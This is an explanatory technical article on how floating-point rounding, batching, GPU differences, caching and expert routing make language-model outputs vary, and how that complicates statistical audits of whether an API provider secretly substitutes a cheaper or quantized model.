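# How Nondeterministic Inference Complicates Checking Which Model an API Serves

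## How does an auditor check which model an API serves?

Most people who use a large language model reach it through an API, an interface that lets a program send a prompt to a company's servers and get text back. Many companies sell API access to the same open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and customers choose among these companies by price and speed. The customer names a model in the request, but as Bruckner points out in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), nothing in the exchange proves that the named model produced the answer.

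A customer who doubts that an API serves the large open-weight model she pays for can send the same prompt to the API and to a copy of the model on her own machine, both at temperature 0, the setting that should remove all chance from the output. If the two texts agree for a few sentences and then differ, that doesn't prove the company runs a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this comparison with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Across 100 prompts, the texts from various API services never exactly matched the ones they generated locally. They attribute the mismatches to how graphics processors (GPUs) compute and to differences in the providers' software.

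The *provider* is the company that runs the model, and an *endpoint* is its API for one advertised model. The *auditor* checks the endpoint, usually by comparing its outputs with those of a *reference deployment*, a copy of the advertised model that the auditor trusts. Outsiders cannot run a closed model, so the auditor has to use the developer's own API as the reference. *Substitution* means serving a model other than the advertised one without saying so.

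### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama 3 has 128,256 entries. One pass through the network takes the tokens so far and yields a raw score for every token that could come next. This score is the *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

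Here $T$ is the *temperature*. The natural logarithm of $p_i$ is the *log probability*, or logprob. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, with logits of 5, 4 and 1. At $T = 1$, their probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%, and their logprobs are −0.33, −1.33 and −4.33. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 88%, and raising it to 2 reduces that probability to 57%. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*.

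At any other temperature, the software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Two common filters remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. *Top-p* keeps the fewest top-scoring tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so with p = 0.9 it removes the third token in the example.

The randomness comes from a generator whose starting value, the *seed*, fixes every number that follows. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and most other modern engines add to each logit $\ell_i$ a random number $z_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, multiplied by the temperature $T$. They then pick the token with the largest $\ell_i + T z_i$. This method follows the softmax probabilities exactly, and two machines with the same seed, settings and logits must pick the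 same token.

The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Each choice becomes part of the input for all later ones, so if two copies of a model pick different tokens at one point, the text that follows will usually differ too.

Servers also usually group requests from many customers into a *batch*, because loading the model's weights from memory once for fifty requests is much faster than loading them fifty times. Customers don't control the size of the batch. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results round. Differences that come only from rounding and the order of arithmetic are called *numerical noise*, and they are why greedy decoding can produce different texts for the same prompt.

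### Why a provider might serve something else

The main motive for substituting one model for another is money. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial endpoints whose input prices in March 2026 ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens. A reseller who charges for the most expensive model but forwards requests to the cheapest keeps the difference. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with partial substitution, where the provider diverts only a minority of requests to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues add that a provider may have a less sinister reason, such as sending overflow requests to another version when the servers for one model are overloaded.

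A provider can also serve the same model with its weights stored at lower precision, which is called *quantization*. An FP32 weight takes 32 bits and has about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 covers the same range in 16 bits but keeps only two or three digits. FP8 uses 8 bits. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 distinct values, so the software stores a shared scale factor with each small group of weights.

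For a model with 70 billion weights the arithmetic is simple:

| Format | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| BF16 | 2 | 140 GB |
| FP8 | 1 | 70 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 35 GB (plus scale factors) |

An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 GB of memory. The BF16 version needs at least two H100s, while the 4-bit version fits on one and leaves memory for customers' requests. Smaller weights also take less time to read from memory, so the model generates each token faster.

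The loss in quality from quantization can be hard to notice. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of the questions in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, correctly at its original precision and 77.8% in FP8. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls quantization "the cost-relevant same-weights cheat," but whether it is a cheat depends on what the provider promised. According to its *Provider Routing* documentation, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, lets customers filter endpoints by precision, from 4-bit up to FP32, and has a separate label for "unknown". A provider makes a substitution if it lists BF16 and serves 4-bit, but not if it lists FP8 and serves FP8. If it lists no precision, whether quantization counts as substitution is debatable.

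Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found in *Model Equality Testing* that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models deviated from the published weights.

### What the auditor gets to see

How well an auditor can check an endpoint depends heavily on what the API returns. Every API returns at least text, and *API-TAIL* assumes only that. Its auditor does not even rely on the endpoint to use the requested temperature.

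Some APIs also return logprobs, for the chosen token or for a few top candidates. In a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, seven of eleven providers returned logprobs, for at most 20 tokens per position. Providers can take such access away. After researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full set of logits through a feature that lets customers raise or lower the scores of individual tokens, several major providers removed or restricted that feature.

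With a shared seed, the auditor knows which random numbers the provider used and can repeat the same draw on the reference deployment. vLLM accepts a seed as an ordinary request parameter, so a willing provider can support this easily. Greedy decoding doesn't need a seed because it involves no random draw.

An auditor can learn the most from the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes before the logits. Karvonen and colleagues note that modern models have at least 4,096 of them per token at the relevant layer, too many to send with every answer, so the provider sends a compressed fingerprint instead. The provider has to change its serving software to do this, so activations are useful mainly when the provider cooperates or the customer has leverage over it.

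Whatever the level of access, an auditor who holds the weights can usually check the endpoint's text directly, without generating her own text to compare word by word. She appends the returned text to the prompt and runs both through the reference deployment in a single pass. Because all the tokens are already there, the network computes the logits for every position in parallel. The auditor then reads off the logprob that the reference assigns to each returned token. Under greedy decoding, she can just check whether each token is the reference's highest-ranked token.

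Single-pass scoring avoids the problem in the customer's experiment, where one early difference made everything after it useless for comparison. The reference always continues from the endpoint's own words, so each position gives a fresh comparison. If an endpoint running at $T = 1$ returns the token with a logprob of −4.33 from the earlier example, that alone isn't suspicious, because an honest endpoint would return it a little more than once in a hundred tries. But if the endpoint keeps returning such unlikely tokens more often than their probabilities predict, that is evidence that it differs from the reference.

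Scoring also takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues say this kind of scoring pass often has three to five times the throughput of ordinary generation, and in *API-TAIL* a single GPU scored 200 answers of 30 tokens each in about two minutes.

### Reading the result of a test

An auditor needs numbers to judge whether an endpoint's mismatches are suspicious. In an example with invented numbers, she has 100 factual questions with short answers. She has asked her reference deployment these questions repeatedly and knows that it gives a different answer than before 5% of the time. She then asks the endpoint the same questions and counts the answers that don't match the reference.

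The *null hypothesis* is the explanation that the test tries to reject, here that the endpoint also mismatches 5% of the time. The auditor decides in advance to flag the endpoint at 10 or more mismatches. If the questions are independent, the *false-positive rate*, which is the probability of flagging an endpoint that serves the advertised model, is 2.8%. If a cheaper model would mismatch on 15% of the questions, the same rule flags the endpoint with a probability of 94%, which is the test's *power*. But if the provider diverts only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the expected mismatch rate is 6% and the power falls to 8%.

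Suppose the auditor counts 12 mismatches. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and here it is 0.4%. It is not the probability that the provider is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is.

Fang and colleagues use a test of this form, but they replace the reference's measured mismatch rate with a cautious upper bound because they regard falsely accusing an honest provider as the worse mistake. When a test has no ready formula for the p-value, the auditor can pool the outputs of the endpoint and the reference, shuffle the labels many times, and count how often a random split is at least as different as the real one.

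Raising the threshold from 10 to 12 lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% and the power to 84%. Plotting power against false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve*, and the area under it, the *AUC*, summarizes the test in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen substituted endpoint gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Bruckner, who identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number, reaches 0.971 when the genuine samples come from the same mix of providers as the reference. The AUC can make a test look better than it would be in practice, because it includes thresholds that no auditor would use. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report their AUC at a false-positive rate of 1%.

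All the figures in the example depend on the 5% mismatch rate, which the auditor measured on her own machine. An honest provider may have different GPUs, larger batches or another default temperature. If these raise its mismatch rate to 10%, the rule flags it 55% of the time, even though it serves the model it advertises. The test detects a difference in outputs but not its cause, and the honest causes (numerical noise and differing settings, together *deployment variation*) can produce the same difference as a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit of unofficial resellers, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that a measured divergence shows that an endpoint fails to reproduce the official one, but does not identify the reason or the model behind it. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the auditor would almost certainly detect that 10% is higher than 5%, but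 the larger sample alone would not help her identify the cause.

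## Why does the same model compute different numbers?

Numerical noise arises because computers round the result of almost every addition of fractions, so a long sum depends on the order in which the computer adds its terms. Hardware, software, and the other requests the server is processing all affect this order. Two identical requests to one endpoint can therefore give different numbers.

### Rounding

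A BF16 number has eight significant bits, of which the format stores seven and takes the first for granted. Eight bits are enough for every whole number up to 256. Between 256 and 512, the available numbers are 2 apart, so there is no 257. A computer that adds 1 to 256 in BF16 has to round to 256 or 258. Both are equally close, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last bit is 0, which is 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 258:

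$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\to\; 256 + 1 \;\to\; 256$$

$$256 + (1 + 1) \;\to\; 256 + 2 \;\to\; 258$$

Addition of floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent, is *non-associative*. This means that, unlike in ordinary arithmetic, the way the numbers are grouped can change their sum.

Most GPU software rounds to BF16 only after adding up all the terms. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, multiplications of 16-bit matrices typically keep the running total in FP32. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so both groupings above give 258.

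This makes differences much rarer but doesn't remove them, because FP32 sums also depend on order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of (0.1 − 0.1) + 0.2 and (0.1 + 0.2) − 0.1, whose FP32 results differ in the last bits. The final rounding usually hides such a difference but occasionally magnifies it. If two orders of addition give 256.99997 and 257.00003, a difference of 0.00006, the results round to 256 and 258.

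One BF16 step contains 65,536 FP32 steps, so if two sums differ by ten FP32 steps, the chance that they round to different BF16 values is about 10 in 65,536. One layer of a mid-sized model may produce 4,096 numbers for each token. At that rate, roughly 0.6 of them would differ on average, each by a full BF16 step. The model has dozens of layers with several matrix multiplications in each, and a number that changes in one multiplication enters every sum of the next.

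Even when software accumulates in FP32, a GPU that splits a sum into pieces may combine the subtotals at lower precision. PyTorch allows this by default for BF16 matrix multiplication. If the subtotals are 256, 1 and 1, the order of addition can then change the result, as in the original example.

### How a GPU splits a sum

A *kernel* is a GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. An H100 has up to 132 cores (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors) that can run a kernel in parallel. If there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, each core can compute whole sums without waiting for the others. When there are too few, some cores would sit idle, so it's faster to split each sum among several cores and add their subtotals at the end, which changes the order of addition.

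The number of separate sums depends on how many requests are in the batch. While a model generates text, each request contributes one new token at a time, so a batch of ten requests means ten rows of numbers. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a request's result does not depend on how many or which other requests the GPU processes with it. Most kernels aren't batch-invariant. According to Horace He's post for Thinking Machines, three operations in a standard model need attention to make them batch-invariant, because they involve long sums.

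The simplest of them is RMSNorm, which rescales the activations of each token so that they keep a similar overall size from layer to layer. It divides each activation $x_i$ by the root mean square of all $n$ of them and multiplies by a learned weight $w_i$:

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

The sum under the root has one term per activation, often thousands. With 200 tokens in the batch, every core can compute whole sums. With ten tokens, 122 of the 132 cores would be idle unless the kernel splits the sums. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists the default RMSNorm kernels of vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, as not batch-invariant.

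In matrix multiplication, a core usually computes a square tile of the output, for example 128 by 128 numbers. If the output has 4,096 columns and the server is reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens, there are 8 × 32 = 256 tiles, more than enough for 132 cores. If the server is instead generating text for 100 requests, the output has only 100 rows, which fit into a single row of 32 tiles, and the other 100 cores are idle. The kernel can use more of them by splitting every sum into four pieces, which makes 128 units of work. Engineers call this *split-K*, because K is the usual letter for the length of the sums.

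The batch size can also change which instruction multiplies the matrices. GPUs have units called *tensor cores* that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once, and their instructions come in several block sizes. Using a 256-row instruction for 32 rows would waste most of the work, so software switches to a smaller one, which may add the products in a different order internally. With only one row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

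Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. For each earlier token, the server stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. The kernel compares the new token with every key to get a weight, then adds up the values using those weights, so each sum has one term for every token in the conversation. During generation, each request has only one new token, so splitting the sums along the length of the conversation is often the only way to keep the GPU busy.

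Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, print the relevant lines of an attention kernel that they found while studying kernels written by AI agents. It divides the stored conversation into blocks, or pages, and computes the number of pieces from the batch size and the average number of pages per request. For requests of 1,000 pages each, the formula gives:

| Requests in the batch | Pieces per request |
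|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 16 | 5 |
| 64 | 2 |

If the other 63 requests in the largest batch had only 10 pages each, the average would fall below a threshold and the kernel would not split the long request. The split therefore depends on both the number of other requests and their length. Of the study's 83 agent-written kernels for which batch invariance is a meaningful requirement, 19 violated it.

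### Server load and the thread explanation

Many people have explained the nondeterminism of language models differently. They say that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and each adds its number as it finishes, so the order of addition changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues, for example, write that thread scheduling determines the order. The developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had believed this explanation until he read He's post.

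He argues that the thread explanation is mostly wrong. A kernel has this kind of race if it uses *atomic adds*, which let many cores add to one shared total. The hardware ensures that every addition is counted but doesn't control the order. According to He, though, a forward pass (one run of the network from tokens to logits) usually contains no atomic adds, because large batches provide enough parallel work without them. Where a kernel does split a sum, it can combine the subtotals in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

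He supports this with two short programs. The first multiplies the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the same bits each time, even though many threads run in parallel. The second multiplies one row by a matrix, first on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differ by up to 1,669. The inputs exaggerate this difference because they make the running totals climb to around a billion before most of it cancels, leaving outputs of at most about 1.7 million. The program still shows that batch size alone can change a result, and running it again gives the same discrepancy.

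A server can therefore be perfectly repeatable for a fixed set of requests and still give a customer different answers to the same request, because the customer controls only one request in the set. The number of other requests depends on how busy the server is. He calls this varying load the primary reason nearly all endpoints are nondeterministic, and notes that it applies equally to servers without GPUs.

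Later experiments support this argument well. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports the cleanest test, which used two serving programs and sent requests strictly one at a time, at temperature 0, with reuse of earlier computations switched off. Every repeated run matched in all ten configurations, which covered 277,280 tokens and their logprobs. If racing threads were a normal part of inference, some of those logprobs should have differed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) did the opposite test, running one prompt 50 times in batches of varying size, and got three or four different outputs, depending on the attention kernel. With batch-invariant kernels, there was only one. vLLM's developers evidently accept the same diagnosis, since their *Batch Invariance* page lists deterministic request scheduling and batch invariance as two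 ways to get reproducible output.

A forward pass usually repeats exactly, but He concedes that some matrix multiplication kernels do not. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the classic version of split-K combines its subtotals with atomic adds. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, sums the pieces in a fixed order. But NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library* manual says its promise of identical results does not hold when a program runs several streams of work on the GPU at the same time, because the library may then pick different internal implementations. Intel's library for ordinary processors can also give slightly different results from run to run, according to the company's *Numerical Reproducibility* page.

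He's claim about "nearly all" endpoints is an inference from open-source software, which commercial providers often modify. A provider with its own kernels could have a real race between threads without anyone outside the company knowing. Whether the cause is load or racing threads has limited practical value for an auditor, because both look like random variation from outside. It matters more to a provider who wants to eliminate the variation.

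Horace He acknowledges a larger gap in his explanation, which covers only why a single server can compute different numbers for the same request. It leaves out differences in hardware and software versions, and sums that several GPUs compute together. An auditor who compares an endpoint with her own machine also has to account for these.

### Different GPUs

Software libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication and select one according to the GPU and the shape of the matrices, because a kernel that is fast on one GPU may be slow on another. Identical inputs can therefore be split differently on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran the same seven multiplications on three NVIDIA models, the A100, the L40S and the H100, in FP32 and with the same software. None gave identical bits on all three. The A100 and L40S results never matched, the A100 and H100 results matched on three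 of the seven, and the H100 and L40S results on two. Cooper and colleagues attribute the few matches to the library happening to select the same kernel for both GPUs.

The same kernel can still compute different numbers on different GPUs, because tensor cores changed between generations. When a tensor core adds products of different sizes, it first lines up their digits and cuts off those that don't fit. The number of digits it keeps varies by generation, and NVIDIA doesn't document it, so researchers have had to infer it from experiments. The GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instructions follow a public standard and give the same bits on every generation. When Cooper and colleagues used only these instructions, in a fixed order, all seven multiplications matched on all three GPUs.

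Two GPUs of the same generation may still compute different numbers. NVIDIA promises identical cuBLAS results only on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores. The H100 comes in versions with 114 and 132 cores, so an auditor and a provider may get different results even if both truthfully report using an H100. NVIDIA offers software that returns identical results on different GPUs for certain sums, but only in a mode that the programmer has to request.

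### Several GPUs sharing one model

A model that is too large or too slow on one GPU has to run on several. *Tensor parallelism* splits each layer's weight matrices among the GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* why this split changes the results of some layers but not others.

Suppose a layer computes $XW$, where $X$ holds the activations and $W$ the weights. If each GPU gets some of the columns of $W$, it computes some of the outputs from beginning to end. Placing these outputs side by side involves no addition, so the number of GPUs doesn't change the order within any sum. If each GPU instead gets some of the rows of $W$ and the matching columns of $X$, it computes only a part of every sum. With $C$ GPUs, the full result is

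$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i$$

and the GPUs have to add their subtotals in a step known as *all-reduce*. Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, usually alternate the two arrangements, since the outputs of a column split are already in the right place for the row split that follows. Each attention block and each feed-forward block then ends with an all-reduce.

Splitting a sum across GPUs changes how its terms are grouped, which can change the rounded result. If one GPU adds the products 256, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right and rounds to BF16 after each addition, it gets 256. If two GPUs add two products each, they get subtotals of 256 and 2, for a total of 258. Real kernels round less often, but splitting the sum regroups the additions in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same competition math problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs, the outputs differed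 across all four settings. Batch-invariant kernels alone don't prevent these differences.

Providers can also use several GPUs by putting a full copy of the model on each one, which affects results only by changing how many requests each copy handles. Or they can put different layers on different GPUs, which doesn't change any sum.

The number of GPUs is normally fixed while a server runs, but the order in which the all-reduce adds numbers can still change from request to request. In a common method, the GPUs form a ring and pass subtotals to their neighbors. To keep every connection busy, different portions of the data start at different GPUs, so one number may be computed as (a + b) + c and another as (b + c) + a. A change in batch size shifts the borders between portions, which can change the order used for a request's numbers. Gond and colleagues list the ring method as neither batch-invariant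 nor independent of a request's position in the batch, while some other all-reduce methods are both. The order doesn't matter with two GPUs, because a + b and b + a are equal even with rounding. This is consistent with LMSYS's September 2025 report that SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs but not on more.

### Kernel and library versions

NVIDIA does not guarantee identical results across versions of its software, because an update may contain a different implementation. An honest provider who installs an update can therefore change the logits of every request without changing the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that real deployments mix serving programs, custom kernels and types of GPU. SGLang alone can run attention with FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3 or Triton kernels, and LMSYS had to fix the splits in each separately.

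Some software tunes itself by timing several kernel configurations on the machine it runs on and keeping the fastest. The configuration often includes the number of pieces in a split. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on their three GPUs for nine multiplication shapes, and it selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of the shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, one of the nine selections changed because two configurations were almost equally fast and the timing fluctuated. So two servers with identical parts and software can end up with different kernels, and so can one server before and after a restart.

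These differences remain even if each server is perfectly repeatable. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes variation between runs of one implementation from disagreement between two implementations that are each deterministic.

### Caching and long prompts

Before a model can answer, the server processes the prompt and stores a key and a value for each token. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, as each new turn of a conversation does, the server can reuse the stored keys and values. Most serving programs do this by default, and it is called *prefix caching*. The server then computes only the new part of the prompt, which has fewer rows than the whole prompt, so kernels may split the sums differently.

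He gives the example of an attention kernel that works through the conversation in blocks of 32 tokens. A prompt of 128 tokens takes four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, the 80 cached tokens take three blocks and the 48 new ones take two, with the last block in each group partly empty. The kernel then adds five subtotals instead of four.

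The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* isolate this cause because they ran one request at a time, so the batch could not vary. Switching on prefix caching changed the results of many tasks in which a model uses software tools over several turns. In a further check with 40 items, the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each repetition. Each setting, with and without caching, then reproduced its own results on all 40 items, but the two settings still differed from each other. The server was therefore deterministic given its cache, which depends on what the server did earlier. *Same Request, Different Answer* attributes the difference to the order of addition, but this is an interpretation because the experimenters did not measure what happened inside the kernels.

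One of the two programs in the study, llama.cpp, has a second cache that stores entire conversations. With this cache at its default setting, 31 of 80 tasks came out differently when the experimenters reran them, compared with only one when it was off. Such a cache can confuse an auditor who sends the same prompt repeatedly to measure how much an endpoint varies. The cache may contain none of the prompt when she sends her first request and all of it for the later ones, so the later responses agree with each other more closely than responses to ordinary customers would.

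To stop one long prompt from blocking the others, servers cut prompts into chunks, a technique called *chunked prefill*. LMSYS describes a server with a maximum chunk of 8,192 tokens and two waiting prompts of 6,000 tokens each. The first chunk holds the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt had been 5,000 tokens long, the server would have cut the second after 3,192 tokens. Where the server cuts one customer's prompt therefore depends on the length of another's, and a different cut can change how the attention computation is split.

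### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*. A layer in these models has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can turn a rounding difference into a much larger one. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny change in the activations can swap them, and the token then goes through different weights. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider the mismatch between two systems running the same model much more severe for mixtures of experts. The contents of the batch also matter more, because each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. The number of rows in an expert's multiplication therefore depends on what other customers are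 writing about, even if the total batch size stays the same.

In some designs, other requests can directly affect the choice of expert. Each expert has a limited number of places per batch, and tokens from different requests compete for them. If an expert has room for four tokens and the router picks it for five, one token has to go without that expert, and which one depends on the rest of the batch. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) concludes that such a model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single sequence. This would happen even with exact arithmetic, so it isn't numerical noise.

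It is unclear how many commercial endpoints limit the number of tokens each expert can process. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* is about image models and mainly about training. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes such limits for language models in use, so that the busiest expert doesn't hold up the rest, but a proposal is weak evidence of common practice. If a server lets every token use its chosen experts, however long that takes, tokens don't compete for space and only the effects of rounding remain.

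### Variation within and between endpoints

An auditor can observe some of this variation by sending the same request to one endpoint many times, preferably at different times of day, so that the load and the cache vary. Repeated requests won't show her the effect of the provider's GPU model or library version, which may stay the same for months. The endpoint may return identical outputs each time that still differ from those of her reference deployment. To learn how much such differences matter, she has to run the advertised model on several kinds of hardware and software. Fixing the seed doesn't help with either kind of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a seed controls the random draw but usually can't remove differences that arise in the computation before it.

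The two kinds overlap because an endpoint is often many servers behind one address. If a provider uses both A100s and H100s, two requests to the same endpoint can run on different hardware, a difference normally found between endpoints. The middle column of the table covers only requests that reach the same running server.

| Cause | Between two requests to one server? | Between endpoints? |
|---|---|---|
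| Size and makeup of the batch | Yes, with the load | Yes, since traffic differs |
| Atomic adds or parallel streams | Yes, but uncommon | Yes, if only one provider's software has them |
| Prefix caching | Yes, depending on earlier requests | Yes, since cache settings differ |
| Chunked prefill | Yes, depending on other prompts | Yes, since chunk sizes differ |
| Expert routing | Yes, through rounding or limited places | Yes |
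| GPU architecture and number of cores | No | Yes |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model | No, although the all-reduce order can vary with more than two | Yes |
| Kernel and library versions | No, until an update | Yes |
| Self-tuned kernel configurations | No, until a restart | Yes, even with identical hardware |

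## How large is the noise, and when does it change the text?

Numerical noise in 16-bit arithmetic typically changes the gap between the two best logits by less than 0.1. The best token usually leads by several whole units, so it is still selected. But Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that processing a request alongside others changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of the tokens generated by five open models under greedy decoding. At the upper end of that range, an answer of a few hundred tokens will almost certainly contain a changed token, and the text after it will usually differ too.

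### Near ties

Under greedy decoding, noise changes the output only if it puts another token on top. Suppose the best token leads the second-best by a gap $g$, and the noise in this gap follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The two tokens then swap places with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-g/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a gap of 0.01 flips about 31% of the time, a gap of 0.05 flips 0.6% of the time, and a gap of 0.1 flips about three times in ten million. If no other token has a serious chance, a gap of 0.01 means probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%, and a gap of 0.1 means 52.5% and 47.5%. A position where noise can realistically swap the two best tokens is a *near tie*.

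Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% as the next word. On a different hardware setup, with the same text so far, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. So the two logits were probably one BF16 step apart in the first run and equal in the second.

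Real noise is therefore less smooth than the normal curve, and exact ties are common. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran a small model on 100 grade-school math problems in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with a smaller range but steps eight times finer. The two texts differed for 59 problems, and in 30 of these the two best tokens had identical logits at the point where the texts first differed. Software resolves an exact tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, so the smallest change in either logit can change which token is chosen.

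Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the noise in the gap directly. They ran text through a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared the gaps at 32,640 positions:

| Format | Significant bits | Standard deviation of the noise | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 0.084 | 320 (1.0%) |
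| FP16 | 11 | 0.0105 | 45 (0.1%) |
| FP32 | 24 | 0.000012 | 0 |

FP16 has three more significant bits than BF16, and its noise is eight times smaller, as expected from its finer steps. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps didn't change because the underlying error was too small to reach the next step. With the BF16 figure, the formula above gives a flip probability of 12% for a gap of 0.1, so the example with 0.02 is mild compared with most deployments. The model is tiny, but a rougher check on two models with 7 billion parameters gave similar flip rates of 0.4% and 1.0%.

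How often noise changes a token also depends on how common near ties are. In 2.6 million tokens from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Cooper and colleagues found a median gap of between 4 and 19, depending on the model. Only about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. Below that point, the share of positions with a gap smaller than $x$ is roughly $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. If noise shifts the gap by $\Delta$, the probability of a flip at a random position is then about

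$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,E|\Delta|$$

The factor of one half is there because noise widens the gap as often as it narrows it. Cooper and colleagues measured a median shift of about 0.06 between different GPUs in BF16. With a typical shift of that size and $\rho = 0.1$, $p$ is 0.3%. Because the relation is linear, halving the noise halves the number of flips, but even very small noise can still cause some.

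### After the first changed token

Once a token flips, the two runs continue from different contexts. Chu and colleagues measured the effect on the stored keys and values in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between a batched run and a deterministic reference stayed flat until the first changed token, then jumped to 41 times its earlier size for the keys and 44 times for the values.

Errors build up from layer to layer within one pass through the network, but the evidence is against a steady build-up along the text, which is how Yuan and colleagues explain the divergence of long outputs. The flat stretch before the jump is part of that evidence. Chu and colleagues found no measurable growth from token to token in any of their five models, and in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests the noise varied by only about 5% with the position in the text. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026), a study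 of cached computation in FP16, attributes early flips to the model's uncertainty at that point, not to larger numerical errors.

If the noise stays constant, each token carries about the same risk, and the probability that an answer of $L$ tokens contains at least one flip is $1-(1-p)^L$. For $p = 0.3\%$:

| Length of the answer | Probability of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 9% |
| 100 tokens | 26% |
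| 300 tokens | 59% |
| 1,000 tokens | 95% |

Cooper and colleagues compared this kind of calculation with the divergence they measured across models, tasks and arithmetic methods. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5, which is fairly close for a formula that treats every token as independent.

With single-pass scoring, each flip causes a mismatch at only one position. At a flip rate of 0.5%, the auditor would see about five isolated mismatches in a 1,000-token answer from the claimed model.

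Different texts can still lead to the same result. Du and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter model produced identical text in BF16 and FP16 only 26.2% of the time, but both programs passed the tests or both failed 97.6% of the time. Comparing outcomes is therefore far less sensitive to noise than comparing text, but an outcome is also weaker evidence of which model produced it.

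### Noise in sampled text

At temperatures above 0, two runs with different seeds would differ even with exact arithmetic, but noise also shifts the probabilities from which the software draws each token. If the choice is between two tokens and the first has probability $p$, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$ at a temperature of 1. With $\delta = 0.02$, a probability of 50% becomes 50.5%, while 99% becomes 99.02%.

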